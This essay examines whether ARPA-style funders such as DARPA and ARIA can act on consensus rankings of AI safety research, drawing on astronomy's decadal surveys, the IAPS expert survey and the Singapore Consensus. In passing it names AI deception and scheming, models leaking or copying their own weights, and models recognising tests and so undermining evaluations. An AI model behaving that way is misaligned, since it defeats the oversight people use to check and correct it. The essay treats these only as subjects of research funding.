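# Can ARPA-Style Funders Such as DARPA and ARIA Act on Consensus Research Priorities?

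## Programme managers and consensus surveys: two ways to set research priorities

An ARPA-style funder is a public research funder modelled on the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which the US Department of Defense founded in 1958 and later renamed DARPA. It hires experts for a few years at a time and lets each one choose a technical goal, pick the teams to pursue it and stop work that is failing. In a consensus ranking, by contrast, many experts pool their judgments into an ordered list of research priorities that they hope funders will follow. The best-known example is the decadal survey, through which American astronomers have advised the government on priorities since 1964.

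The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an ARPA-style funder, has put money into alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as intended, including as they become more capable. Researchers have also begun to rank the field's problems. Whether an ARPA-style funder can act on such a ranking depends on how programme managers and consensus surveys set priorities in practice, and on what "act on" means.

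### The ARPA model

The United States created ARPA as part of its response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik 1 in October 1957, to prevent further technological surprises. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018) recount in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the agency first oversaw the space programme while NASA was starting up, then turned in 1960 to high-risk military technology that private firms were not supporting. Under Jack Ruina, who directed ARPA in the 1960s, programme managers had considerable autonomy in building their programmes and could carry unspent money into the following year.

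That freedom has varied over time. During the Vietnam War the agency moved towards nearer-term military uses, and Congress began to require that all military funding serve a specific military function. Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, made wider use of go/no-go milestones, ending projects that missed them, and the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half while he was director. So "the ARPA model" is a simplified picture of an agency that has changed a good deal under different directors.

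Other departments copied the DARPA model anyway. Homeland Security got HSARPA in 2002, and the intelligence agencies got IARPA a few years later. Congress authorised ARPA-E, for energy, in 2007 and first funded it in 2009. ARPA-H, for health, and ARIA followed in the 2020s. Issues in Science and Technology's *A New Model for Philanthropy?* counts ARPA-E and IARPA as successful clones. Azoulay and colleagues are more guarded. They point out that a single large success can justify many failures, and that politicians decide whether to keep an agency going before anyone can measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas arise. When they wrote, ARPA-E had produced nothing comparable to the internet or GPS.

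Their account of the model is based on DARPA and ARPA-E and has four parts. Organisational flexibility makes the other three possible. ARPA-E's director reports directly to the Secretary of Energy, and all its programme directors (its name for programme managers) report to one deputy. DARPA, which spent about $3 billion in 2018 through roughly 100 programme managers, has only one more layer of management. Both agencies hire outside civil service rules, from universities, companies and other parts of government, usually for a single term of three to five years. Their contracts are also flexible, so a DARPA manager can get millions of dollars to a team almost overnight.

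The next step is bottom-up programme design. "Bottom" here means the agency's own staff, although an astronomer would take it to mean the research community. A new programme director at ARPA-E may spend up to 18 months of a 36-month contract designing a programme, which is a time-limited set of projects with one technical goal. The director talks to researchers and companies, holds workshops, looks for a neglected need, and pitches a programme to the agency's leaders, who accept it or ask for more exploration. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each. The goals are often numerical. For its 2010 programme on electricity storage, ARPA-E would consider only concepts with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.

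Richard Van Atta, a defence analyst, told Congress in 2007 that the DARPA programme manager "is not told what to do" but still needs approval from an office director and the head of the agency. Leaders can also influence which programmes are proposed through hiring. For example, ARPA-E might hire someone with a background in geology in the hope of getting a geothermal programme.

The third part of the model is discretion in project selection, its most visible departure from ordinary practice. Most public funders ask a panel of experts to score proposals, and may then sort them by average score. DARPA's managers can choose without any outside review. ARPA-E, which is more exposed politically, collects reviewers' scores but lets its programme directors depart from them. About half of the projects it funded between 2009 and 2015 would have missed the cut if it had selected by average score alone.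 Azoulay and colleagues defend this discretion by arguing that combining opinions yields the least controversial set of proposals, and that peer reviewers tend to mark down novelty. A consensus ranking also combines opinions, but about research problems rather than individual proposals. Anyone proposing a ranking to an ARPA-style funder has to settle, among other things, whether the objection applies to problems too.

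The last element is active management, which means changing a project's budget, milestones or length while it runs, or ending it early. Teams at both agencies report every quarter. At ARPA-E the changes have more often been expansions than cuts, but projects that miss major milestones are far more likely to end early. The usual contrast is with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder of biomedical research that picks people and lets them choose their own direction. Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, treats the two as opposites, with investigators' freedom at one end and empowered programme staff at the other. The comparison does not automatically favour DARPA, since an earlier study by Azoulay and other co-authors found that Hughes investigators published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. The ARPA model gives some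 of the researcher's freedom to the manager, so the manager's quality matters a great deal.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the four parts work only together. A manager who backs controversial projects needs the power to end them, for example, and someone talented enough to be trusted with one decision will expect to make the others. They say nobody has yet explored this hypothesis for research programmes. If they are right, using an outside list to choose problems could affect the rest of the model too.

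### The decadal survey

A single committee of astronomers who wanted more ground-based telescopes produced the first decadal survey in 1964. The National Academies, the private body that advises the US government on science, has since repeated the exercise about once a decade, and its *Space Science Decadal Surveys* says the surveys now cover five disciplines. The US Code's *National Academies decadal surveys* (2020) requires NASA's Administrator to periodically commission surveys that recommend priorities for the next decade and include independent cost estimates.

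Astro2020, the seventh survey in astronomy, came out in November 2021. NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy sponsored the survey and were to receive its advice. Sponsors also help to draft a survey's instructions. The National Academies' *Statement of Task, Additional Guidance, and Panel Descriptions* called for a committee of about 18 people to identify and rank the highest-priority activities, weighing the scientific case for each against its cost, risk and technological readiness. The instructions excluded some things, including telescopes already under construction and most of the dark-matter searches that particle physicists run.

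Researchers then sent in almost 900 white papers, short submissions arguing for a scientific question, a proposed instrument or a change in the profession. Thirteen panels worked under the committee. Six surveyed areas of science, and each had to name four important questions and one area of great promise for discovery. Five considered telescopes, space missions and other observing projects, using the science panels' findings, the proponents' submissions, and independent evaluations of cost and risk. The remaining two dealt with research foundations, such as theory and computing, and with the state of the profession. The committee merged the panels' suggestions into one programme for the whole field, and outside reviewers checked the report before publication.

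The committee set priorities within categories of cost and type, so the result is not quite a single ordered list. The National Academies' *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2021) warns that the order of projects in its summary tables is not a ranking. Among large space missions, those above $1.5 billion, the top priority was a telescope with an aperture of about six metres that could look for signs of life on planets around other stars. Preparation for a far-infrared and an X-ray telescope, at $3 billion to $5 billion each, was to start five years later. On the ground, the top priority was a large American investment in two giant telescopes, the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile and the Thirty Meter Telescope planned for Hawaii. The committee also gave agencies decision rules for adjusting the plan if circumstances change.

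The committee ranked activities with a price, rather than scientific questions. In the previous astronomy survey, Astro2010, the science panels produced 20 questions and six discovery areas and gave them all equal priority. Nobody asked the panels to rank them, and the panels did not want to. A later review, the National Academies' *The Space Science Decadal Surveys* (2015), considered whether surveys should rank scientific goals before choosing how to pursue them, and concluded that this was impossible. Nobody can know whether finding habitable worlds matters more than understanding how black holes grow, but astronomers can say which proposed telescope would make the most progress for the money, and priorities among the questions emerge partly from that.

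NASA has followed Astro2020's recommendation closely. The six-metre telescope is now called the Habitable Worlds Observatory, and *Habitable Worlds Observatory's Concept and Technology Maturation* (Bolcar, Levine and colleagues, 2026) dates its project office to August 2024. The committee wanted the technology to mature before NASA approved a flagship, and the agency set up a programme for that purpose, which NASA's *Great Observatory Maturation Program (GOMAP)* describes.

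NSF has had a harder time. In February 2024 its governing board capped what the agency might contribute to building the giant telescopes at $1.6 billion. AIP (the American Institute of Physics) reported that the cap made it unlikely NSF would fund both. Under the next year's budget proposal, NSF would move the Magellan telescope into final design and commit no more money to the Thirty Meter Telescope, because it could not afford two projects costing billions each, according to Civil Beat's *Funding Cuts May Doom The Long Stalled Thirty Meter Telescope* (2025). As of April 2026, the Magellan telescope still needed federal approval for construction money, according to Universe Magazine's *Seven mirrors against the dark Universe* (2026).

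Shortfalls like this are normal. The National Academies found in 2015 that, with few exceptions, survey committees have recommended more than agencies could even begin within the decade. The National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Vision*, a call for experts to carry out a midterm review, describes funding since Astro2020 as "substantially below" what the survey's committee assumed. The reviewers will judge how far the agencies have kept to the plan, but NASA's *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey* (2026) says they should not revisit its priorities.

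The survey process takes about two years and leaves many astronomers disappointed, but they accept it, mostly because of what they need to buy. A space telescope costs billions, takes decades, and serves researchers who will never build one themselves. NASA cannot start ten and keep the best, so somebody has to choose before the money is spent, and a field that argues in public about its flagship may end up without one. Congress and the White House budget office also want a documented consensus against which to check an agency's plans. People in Washington have praised the surveys as a "sword and shield", useful for winning approval of a mission and for protecting it afterwards.

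There is some evidence that the surveys protect funding. Steven Squyres, who chaired the 2011 planetary science survey, recalls in the National Academies' 2015 review that researchers rallied around it when deep cuts threatened, and that some of the money came back. The review is insiders' testimony, since the National Academies run the surveys and NASA paid for the study. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reported that Congress had protected "top priority decadal missions" from proposed cuts, though the missions it listed were outside astrophysics. The protection also has to hold every year. Payload's *Space Science’s Golden Age Problem* puts the White House's latest proposed cut to NASA astrophysics at 65%, and mentions a leaked 2025 document in which Jared Isaacman, then the nominee to lead NASA, called for a fresh look at decadal priorities. He later described it as very early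 thinking.

### Three meanings of "act on"

A funder can follow a ranking, consult it, or arrive at the same priorities independently. To tell which happened, one can ask what the funder would have done if the ranking had been different.

A funder follows a ranking if it funds projects in the ranked order and departs from it only for reasons such as a budget cut. NASA comes close in its work on the Habitable Worlds Observatory. If the committee had ranked the X-ray telescope first, NASA would presumably be preparing that telescope now.

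A funder that consults a ranking treats it as one input among several. A different ranking might have changed the decision, but cost, timing or the funder's own judgment can outweigh the ranking. NSF's choice between the giant telescopes looks like an example, since the committee had recommended investing in both and NSF then chose based on what it could afford. A funder can also consult a ranking without agreeing with it. A programme manager who reads one to find an important problem that nobody is funding has consulted it, even if the problem is near the bottom.

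Coinciding with a list of priorities is weaker than acting on it. A funder's choice coincides with the list when the funder supports something on it for its own reasons and would have done so without the list. For example, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to use formal verification, which is machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification. A ranking of alignment research might well include formal verification, but that overlap would not show that anyone at ARIA had used the ranking. People who compile rankings may be tempted to count the overlap as influence, but to show influence they would need evidence that a decision would otherwise have gone differently.

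Funders still have reasons to want a ranking of alignment research. The field ranges from studying what happens inside a neural network to finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the case for one line of work often depends on assumptions about future AI that other researchers reject. An agency with few specialists would struggle to compare them. A documented consensus could give it a starting point and perhaps help it defend its spending to a minister or legislator. Researchers might hope for what the planetary scientists got, a common position to defend when budgets shrink.

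Most alignment researchers, however, are not waiting for one shared instrument that costs billions. A funder can back several approaches at once and drop some later, so alignment researchers are under less pressure to agree than astronomers are. They would also more often be ranking questions or approaches than costed projects, and the Astro2010 panels declined to rank questions.

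## What existing rankings of alignment research tell a funder

Two documents from May 2025 come closest to a decadal survey of alignment research. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked researchers to rate research areas and ranked the areas by score. A conference in Singapore listed priorities without ranking them. Both documents also cover subjects outside alignment, such as protecting AI models from theft, and neither estimates the cost of particular projects, as astronomers' decadal surveys do.

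### How IAPS scored 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. They started from a published review of open problems in language model safety and revised their list of areas with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, many of them first authors of papers that exemplified one of the areas. Only 53 took part, between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025.

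Each respondent picked the categories they knew and, for each area in those categories, rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra, targeted funding over the next two years would produce significant, measurable advances.

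O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability

Scores could range from 1 to 25. The ranking excludes 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on at least one question, which leaves 76. The table shows the top five and three lower-ranked areas discussed later in this section.

| Rank | Research area | Promise | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) |
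|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New abilities that emerge with scale | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| 2 | Tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| 4 | Monitoring of language-model agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
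| 44 | Access control | 13.06 | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 13.06 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) |
| 54 | Formal verification | 11.80 | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) |

The top-ranked area is forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow. Most of the others near the top involve finding out what models can already do, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Techniques for making models behave as intended generally ranked lower. Debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's reasoning and a person judges the arguments, ranked 32nd.

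The survey's advice to funders does not always match its scores. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that anyone with less than $10 million and two years fund dangerous-capability evaluations, multi-agent testbeds and "scalable oversight tools", citing high promise and strong consensus. Scalable oversight means supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check. The survey's five areas in that category, which include debate, ranked between 32nd and 69th. The recommendation may refer to monitoring agents, which came fourth, but a funder who read only the summary could pay for work that respondents rated as middling.

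### How much one answer can change

The top-ranked area's score depends on three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of the three people had answered 4 instead, the area would have fallen to third. If that person had answered 3, average importance would have been 4.33, the score would have been 18.4, and the area would have fallen to sixth.

More raters make a ranking more reliable, but one rater can still change it. Research on detecting hidden capabilities had the most raters, sixteen, and came sixth with a score of 18.59. If one of them had rated its importance two points lower, its score would have dropped by only half a point, but it would have tied for eighth because the scores there are so close. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional, which seems right. A funder can reasonably infer that these respondents preferred monitoring agents to studying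 the mathematics of how neural networks train, which came last, but it can infer very little from the order within the top ten.

A larger sample would not make the scores fully comparable, because different people rated different areas. About a dozen respondents rated provable safety, while only four rated cyber evaluations, and one group may have marked more harshly than another. People may also have favoured their own line of work, which nobody could check because the survey was anonymous. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues read this as broad optimism about the field, but one would also expect it from people rating subjects they had chosen to work on. Nobody compared the areas with one another, as a single committee has to do with the panels' suggestions in astronomy.

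Twenty-nine areas are missing from the ranking only because too few people answered. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions that were not among the original 105.

### What the $10 million question does to long-term bets

O'Brien and colleagues chose $10 million and two years because many funders make decisions on roughly that scale. They acknowledge that this disadvantages research that needs more money or takes longer to produce results. A typical ARPA-E programme has about three times that budget, so a programme manager could accept every answer in the survey and still sensibly choose an area ranked near the bottom.

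The survey has a separate table of nine areas that respondents considered important but much less tractable at this scale. Most involve security:

- access control, which limits who and what can reach a model's internal parameters (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability)
- the integrity of hardware and software supply chains (4.57 and 3.00)
- preventing a model from leaking its own parameters or copying them elsewhere (4.00 and 2.75)
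- secure storage of parameters and encryption keys (4.50 and 3.25)
- confidential computing, which protects a model inside secure hardware while it runs (4.57 and 3.43)
- detecting tampered models or poisoned training data (4.00 and 3.00)

The other three are closer to alignment: understanding how language models reason (5.00 and 3.50), getting models to reveal knowledge they do not report (4.25 and 3.25), and training stronger systems with the help of weaker ones (4.00 and 3.22).

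"Not tractable" is slightly too strong for these scores. A 3 meant "neutral", and only access control and the prevention of self-copying averaged less than that. Understanding how models reason even came 12th in the main ranking. Still, an agency with more to spend may find this table more useful than the ranking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes of two to five years for the security areas. But they did not ask what $50 million over five years would achieve, so the table shows where experts doubt that a small grant would work, but not whether a large one would.

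The formula also heavily penalizes low tractability. If every expert strongly agreed that an area was important but strongly disagreed that $10 million over two years would help, the area would score 5 × 1 = 5, which would beat only the area in last place.

The promise score also isn't an estimate of expected benefit, although it looks like one because it multiplies importance by tractability. Respondents rate importance assuming that researchers solve the area's core problems and that someone uses the solutions, but they rate tractability only by measurable progress. An area where money reliably produces some progress but almost never a solution could therefore score well. And a five-point agreement scale cannot show that solving one problem would prevent a hundred times as much harm as solving another. ARPA-style funders especially need to know how large the benefits could be, because they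 count on a few very large successes.

### Where formal verification stands

Two of the survey's areas are close to what ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to do. "Building verifiable and robust AI architectures", which means designing AI systems so that people can prove things about them, ranked 45th of 76. Its description mentions "guaranteed safe AI", and the first example O'Brien and colleagues cite is a 2024 paper led by David Dalrymple of ARIA. The other area, "Formal verification of AI systems", ranked 54th. Neither area was short of raters.

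The experts disagreed about verifiable architectures more than about anything else in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues measured disagreement by averaging the variances of the importance and tractability ratings, and this area's figure was 2.80. The next highest were feature and circuit analysis, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do (2.56), datacentre security (2.21), limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks (2.00) and tamper-proofing hardware (1.95). The figure for detecting hidden capabilities was 0.29. The variances for verifiable architectures are so large that at least one person must have given the area a 1 and at least one a 5 on each scale.

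By a rough calculation, if the twelve raters were a random sample and their two sets of ratings were independent, one standard error either side of 13.06 would run from about 10.6 (61st place) to 15.5 (24th place). The range would be wider if raters who thought the area important also tended to think it tractable.

Access control and verifiable architectures have the same score to two decimal places, but for quite different reasons. The raters of access control thought it vital but doubted that $10 million would achieve much, so a funder might consider a bigger budget. Experts disagreed about verifiable architectures, so a funder would first have to decide which of them to believe.

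Averages also keep contested areas away from the top. If half the raters gave an area 5 on both questions and the other half gave it 1, it would average 3 on each, score 3 × 3 = 9, and rank about 67th. Azoulay and colleagues' objection to pooling opinions on proposals therefore also applies to rankings of research problems that rely on averages. The five areas on which raters agreed most closely in the IAPS survey are all in its top 15, partly because an area cannot average close to 5 if several people gave it low marks.

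This does not mean that verifiable architectures are a neglected opportunity, because the sceptical raters may be right. They chose to rate the provable safety category, so they probably knew something about the subject. But a programme manager looking for a bet that a committee would reject might learn more from the table of disagreements than from the ranking.

### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore conference did not score research priorities, so it avoided the problems of scoring. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a planning committee of eight, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wrote a consultation draft. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review backed by 33 governments, and on research agendas from companies, academics and government bodies. More than 100 people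 from 11 countries discussed the draft on 26 April 2025. The committee then revised it over several rounds to reflect points of broad agreement and published the result on 8 May.

It sorts technical research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe harms are. Development covers specifying, building and checking a trustworthy system, and control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. The research is grouped by function, and neither the groups nor the topics within them are ranked by priority.

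Formal verification gets a good deal of space. One section, on "guaranteed safety by design", describes turning parts of what a model has learned into verified code, building models of the world with formal guarantees, and assembling systems from smaller verified components. Another section, on verification, suggests that quantitative methods could eventually give assurances like those for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but notes that they cannot yet do so for the most advanced AI systems.

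ARIA could point to these passages as support for its programme, but they are poor evidence that the document influenced the agency. Dalrymple was a contributor, listed under ARIA, and the section on guaranteed safety cites his paper, so ARIA may have influenced the list. The list is also broad enough to include most technical safety projects. A funder can use it to check for gaps, but it is unlikely to settle any particular decision.

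### The 2026 lists

More than 100 participants from 13 countries met in Singapore for a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in July, adds a fourth group, societal resilience, which means preparing institutions and infrastructure for failures and misuse that prevention does not stop.

The new edition goes further towards setting priorities, though it still gives no scores or numbered order. Its contributors call three lines of work critical in light of the past year: dealing with growing misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and developing evaluations and controls for AI systems that undermine oversight. They also list the research that experts judge most urgent in seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control.

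Formal verification has become less prominent. The contributors now discuss safe-by-design approaches within a section on quantitative verification, and describe current methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems. None of the urgent directions in the seven policy areas refers to that section. The closest is a proposal to use AI systems that do not pursue their own goals as a check on agents. Some researchers hope this check could come with mathematical bounds on error.

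Some of the changes show how quickly a ranking in this field can become outdated. IAPS's respondents ranked evaluations of deception third and considered them highly tractable. By 2026, some models could recognise when they were being tested, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that this had undermined some existing evaluations. It also calls for better ways to measure how far AI companies are automating their own research. The IAPS survey had included evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research, but too few people rated that area to rank it. Alignment researchers might need a new survey every year or two, rather than every ten years as in astronomy.

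O'Brien and colleagues hoped to update their survey continuously. The closest thing to an update from 2026 is *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of security by researchers from other organisations, mainly the security company Irregular and the research organisation RAND. They interviewed senior experts, then asked 14 people at a workshop to score the most promising priorities. Seven more experts judged how difficult each would be to carry out. The researchers published one top ten for importance and another for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort required and how much others are already doing.

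Only two priorities made both the importance and cost-effectiveness lists: sharing information about security incidents, and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. A national strategy to deter attacks on AI assets ranked first for importance, and an online hub of security resources ranked first for cost-effectiveness. Formal verification of security properties ranked ninth for importance and missed the cost-effectiveness list. This is narrower than guaranteed safe AI because it aims to rule out specific actions, such as an AI system sending data out without permission. As in the IAPS survey, the experts were more convinced that verification is important than that it is a good use of additional funding.

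Some contributors to this agenda have a commercial interest in its recommendations. Irregular, whose staff helped design the method, sells services that several of the recommendations would help promote. Gekker and colleagues also disclose that one author co-founded Watertight AI, a company that could benefit from the recommendation on formal verification. RAND arranged independent peer review and told the reviewers about these interests, but a funder should still know about them.

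The largest recent exercise ranks risks instead of research. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses. The 272 participants judged how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who should be responsible for managing them. The study does not cover whether anyone could reduce those risks at a reasonable cost. The paper proposes a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different mitigations are, which would be closer to what a funder needs.

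## How a programme manager chooses a problem, and which alignment problems qualify

Anyone who wants a programme manager to use one of these rankings has to reach the manager early. At DARPA, ARPA-E and ARIA, choosing a problem takes months, often starts before the manager has the job, and is largely over by the time the agency invites proposals.

### Hiring someone with a direction in mind

*DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs* (Cheney and Van Atta, 2019) traced how nine DARPA programmes began and found no standard procedure. Ideas came from researchers, the armed services, advisers and companies. The nine were not a random sample, and many dated from unusual periods in the agency's history, but they make it unlikely that managers usually start without ideas from others.

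The problem that led to DARPA's first stealth aircraft came from the military, not from the DARPA manager who collected the designs. In 1974 Chuck Myers, a Pentagon official in charge of air warfare programmes, described to DARPA's Robert Moore a combat aircraft that radar could barely detect. Moore asked Ken Perko, a manager who had recently come from the Air Force and had some knowledge of the field, to collect designs from manufacturers.

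A later programme on analysing large data sets began with Gunnar Carlsson, a Stanford mathematician who thought that topology, the mathematics of shape, could reveal patterns in data. Benjamin Mann, who worked on mathematics funding at NSF, arranged for Carlsson to lecture there and for Douglas Cochran, a DARPA programme manager, to attend. Cochran paid for a small trial, which DARPA calls a seedling, and used the prospect of a full programme to recruit Mann. He also advised Mann on the proposal before Mann met the agency's director. Mann joined DARPA in June 2004 with a problem and a lead researcher in mind. The trial found patterns that existing methods had missed, and the director approved the full programme.

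That office expected candidates to bring fairly well-developed ideas to their interviews, and the director often sent them away with more questions to answer. In *The DARPA Model*, a former manager describes meeting the director and says that three weeks later they were working at DARPA on ideas they had chosen themselves.

ARIA has recently moved some of this choice from its programme directors to its leaders. Its first directors began by defining an "opportunity space", a broad area likely to yield breakthroughs. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, a space must be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential impact, and ripe for new talent, perspectives or resources to make a difference. In August 2026 the agency announced seven ready-made spaces for future directors. Kathleen Fisher, its chief executive, explains in ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* that directors had kept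 converging on the same technologies, and that new directors can now start building programmes on their first day. One of the seven, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", contains Safeguarded AI and a newer programme called Scaling Trust. Fisher says in *Become an ARIA Programme Director* that candidates for the next group of directors, who start in May 2027, don't need a fully formed plan.

A ranking could have the most influence at this stage. No manager has a programme yet, so an agency's leaders can use a ranking to decide which fields to recruit from without overruling anybody. If ARIA's leaders concluded from a ranking that monitoring AI agents deserved more attention, they could look for a director who knows the subject and leave the details to that person. They could also add or redraw an opportunity space, which would influence several directors at once. Fisher expects the spaces to change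 as science does.

Once programme directors are hired, there are few opportunities to influence which problems they choose. ARPA-E has about 15 programme directors at a time, and each typically creates one programme in a three-year term, so the agency chooses roughly five problems a year. A ranking of research priorities that appears 18 months into a director's term probably comes too late to influence that director's choice.

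### Consulting researchers and users

A new manager then has to turn a direction into a problem. DARPA's managers talk to military liaisons about what the services need and to scientists about what might be possible. Some of these conversations happen through standing groups such as ISAT, the Information Science and Technology group, and others are informal. A manager may fly in a group of scientists to brainstorm. ARPA-E's directors look for neglected needs, which Azoulay and colleagues call "white space".

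A programme manager could use a ranking as one more source of advice. For a manager new to alignment research, it would list the subjects and show roughly what specialists think of each and where they disagree, which might save several weeks of reading. But an anonymous survey gives only scores, so the manager can't ask sceptics what evidence would change their minds, as is possible in a meeting.

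Researchers also tell managers things they would not put in a published survey, such as results from unfinished work, so published rankings leave out most of this information. Azoulay and colleagues stress that programme design depends on researchers' willingness to share such ideas, and that an agency can lose the community's trust by handling them carelessly.

Programmes can also combine subjects that a survey would list separately. One DARPA manager described the work as bringing together communities "that don't naturally talk". ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, for example, deals with AI agents that negotiate and make agreements on behalf of different people, and ARIA wanted cryptographers, roboticists, game theorists and AI security engineers to work on it. Survey respondents who rate only familiar categories may never consider such a combination.

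Workshops and small trials come next, though not always in that order. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* page lists short discovery projects that preceded the programme, and a workshop on 13 and 14 October 2025 at which experts from several fields criticised the plans. DARPA's seedlings serve a similar purpose. At this stage a manager could use a ranking to find claims worth testing. For instance, if specialists disagree about whether anyone can build AI systems with provable properties, a small trial could attempt one before the agency commits tens of millions.

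### Pitching the programme and publishing the call

DARPA's leaders judge a proposed programme with eight questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, devised. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives them in full. They ask:

- what the proposers are trying to do, without jargon
- how people do it today, and the limits of current practice
- what is new in the approach, and why it should succeed
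- who cares, and what difference success would make
- what the risks are
- how much it will cost
- how long it will take
- what the mid-term and final "exams" are

Former DARPA managers treat the Heilmeier questions as an aid to thinking. One former manager, Steven Buchsbaum, calls the questions a "useful conversation starter" in The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0*.

The IAPS survey would help most with the fourth question, through its importance ratings. Its figures on disagreement give some indication of risk. It offers little on cost and time, since O'Brien and colleagues fixed both in advance. A ranking of broad areas also can't be used to show what is new about a particular approach or how to examine it halfway through, so a manager who relied on the survey would still have to write most of the pitch.

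Expert agreement isn't always an advantage at this stage either. Cheney and Van Atta describe fields that DARPA has long supported, including artificial intelligence, where researchers may already agree on the next priorities. The researchers want steady support, but DARPA's leaders worry about paying for incremental work and see disruption as part of their job. A manager who pitched the top item in a consensus ranking might therefore have to explain why DARPA, rather than an ordinary research funder, should pay for it.

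Leaders also look for support from a prospective user, as the stealth programme shows. By 1975 two companies had credible designs, but Heilmeier refused to build a prototype without the Air Force's backing. The Air Force saw little value in the aircraft and had other priorities, especially the fighter that became the F-16. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's research director, won the Air Force's agreement by promising that the money would not come out of its existing programmes. A survey of Air Force officers would probably have ranked the project low, but DARPA needed only enough cooperation to go ahead.

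At ARIA, the programme director publishes a thesis setting out the programme's objectives and approach, and invites comments on it. According to ARIA, the agency's leaders must approve the programme, with advice from a panel of outside reviewers. The Scaling Trust team published its first thesis on 17 November 2025 and a revised one on 10 February 2026, the same day as ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026).

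Anyone could have sent the team a ranking in those twelve weeks, and the revisions suggest what it might have changed. According to ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the revised thesis, the team dropped the game theory of AI as a core part of its research agenda and added work on agents that design their own security protocols. The overall plan stayed the same. Comments on a thesis can probably move money between parts of a programme, but by then the director has spent months on the problem and is unlikely to replace it.

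A ranking is even less useful once the call is out. The team still accepts proposals every quarter, partly to fill gaps that the first projects exposed, and it could consult a ranking about those gaps. Otherwise, it only has to choose among proposals.

### What would happen without the money

ARPA-style funders look for programmes that others would not fund. ARIA requires each one to aim at a capability that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA’s intervention". The law that created ARPA-E directs it to advances that industry is unlikely to attempt because of technical and financial uncertainty. A simple way to express the idea is:

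additional effect = value of success × (chance of success with the money − chance without it)

Suppose a funder is choosing between two research areas and the same grant would have the following effects. The numbers are invented.

| Area | Value of success | Chance without the grant | Chance with it | Rise in chance | Additional effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
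| B | 6 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.6 |

The grant does three times as much good in area B as in area A, because other people will probably solve A anyway. It would have to raise A's chance of success by 0.06 to do as much good there as in B. A panel that ranked areas by value or by chance of success would still put A first, because A is higher on both.

This reversal may not be rare. Important problems tend to attract money, and the more others spend on a problem, the less one extra grant usually adds. A ranking can strengthen this effect, because if other funders follow it, they will move into the top areas and give an agency that wants neglected work more reason to look further down. Gekker and colleagues' two lists of security priorities, which barely overlap, fit this pattern.

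Cost matters as well. If the programme in area B cost three times as much as the one in area A, the two would do equal good per pound. A funder would need to estimate each programme's cost to know which was the better choice.

The IAPS survey is less vulnerable to this problem than a ranking by importance alone. Its tractability question concerned *extra* funding, so respondents had a reason to mark down areas where more money would make no difference. But no question covered whether someone else would soon make the same advances. A respondent could reasonably agree that $10 million would produce better tests of a model's hacking ability, even if AI companies were about to develop similar tests. The importance question did not account for other funding. The survey therefore conflicts only partly with the rule, and the conflict is worst in areas where companies are already working.

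The rule is hard to apply because a programme manager has to guess what companies and other funders will do. For example, ARIA's thesis for Scaling Trust lists three things that AI agents need to act well for people: alignment with their users' preferences, enough intelligence for the task, and ways to coordinate with other agents. ARIA leaves the first two to industry, which it describes as focused on them, and picks coordination because few people are working on it. The team thinks it can make progress even with agents that are neither very capable nor well aligned.

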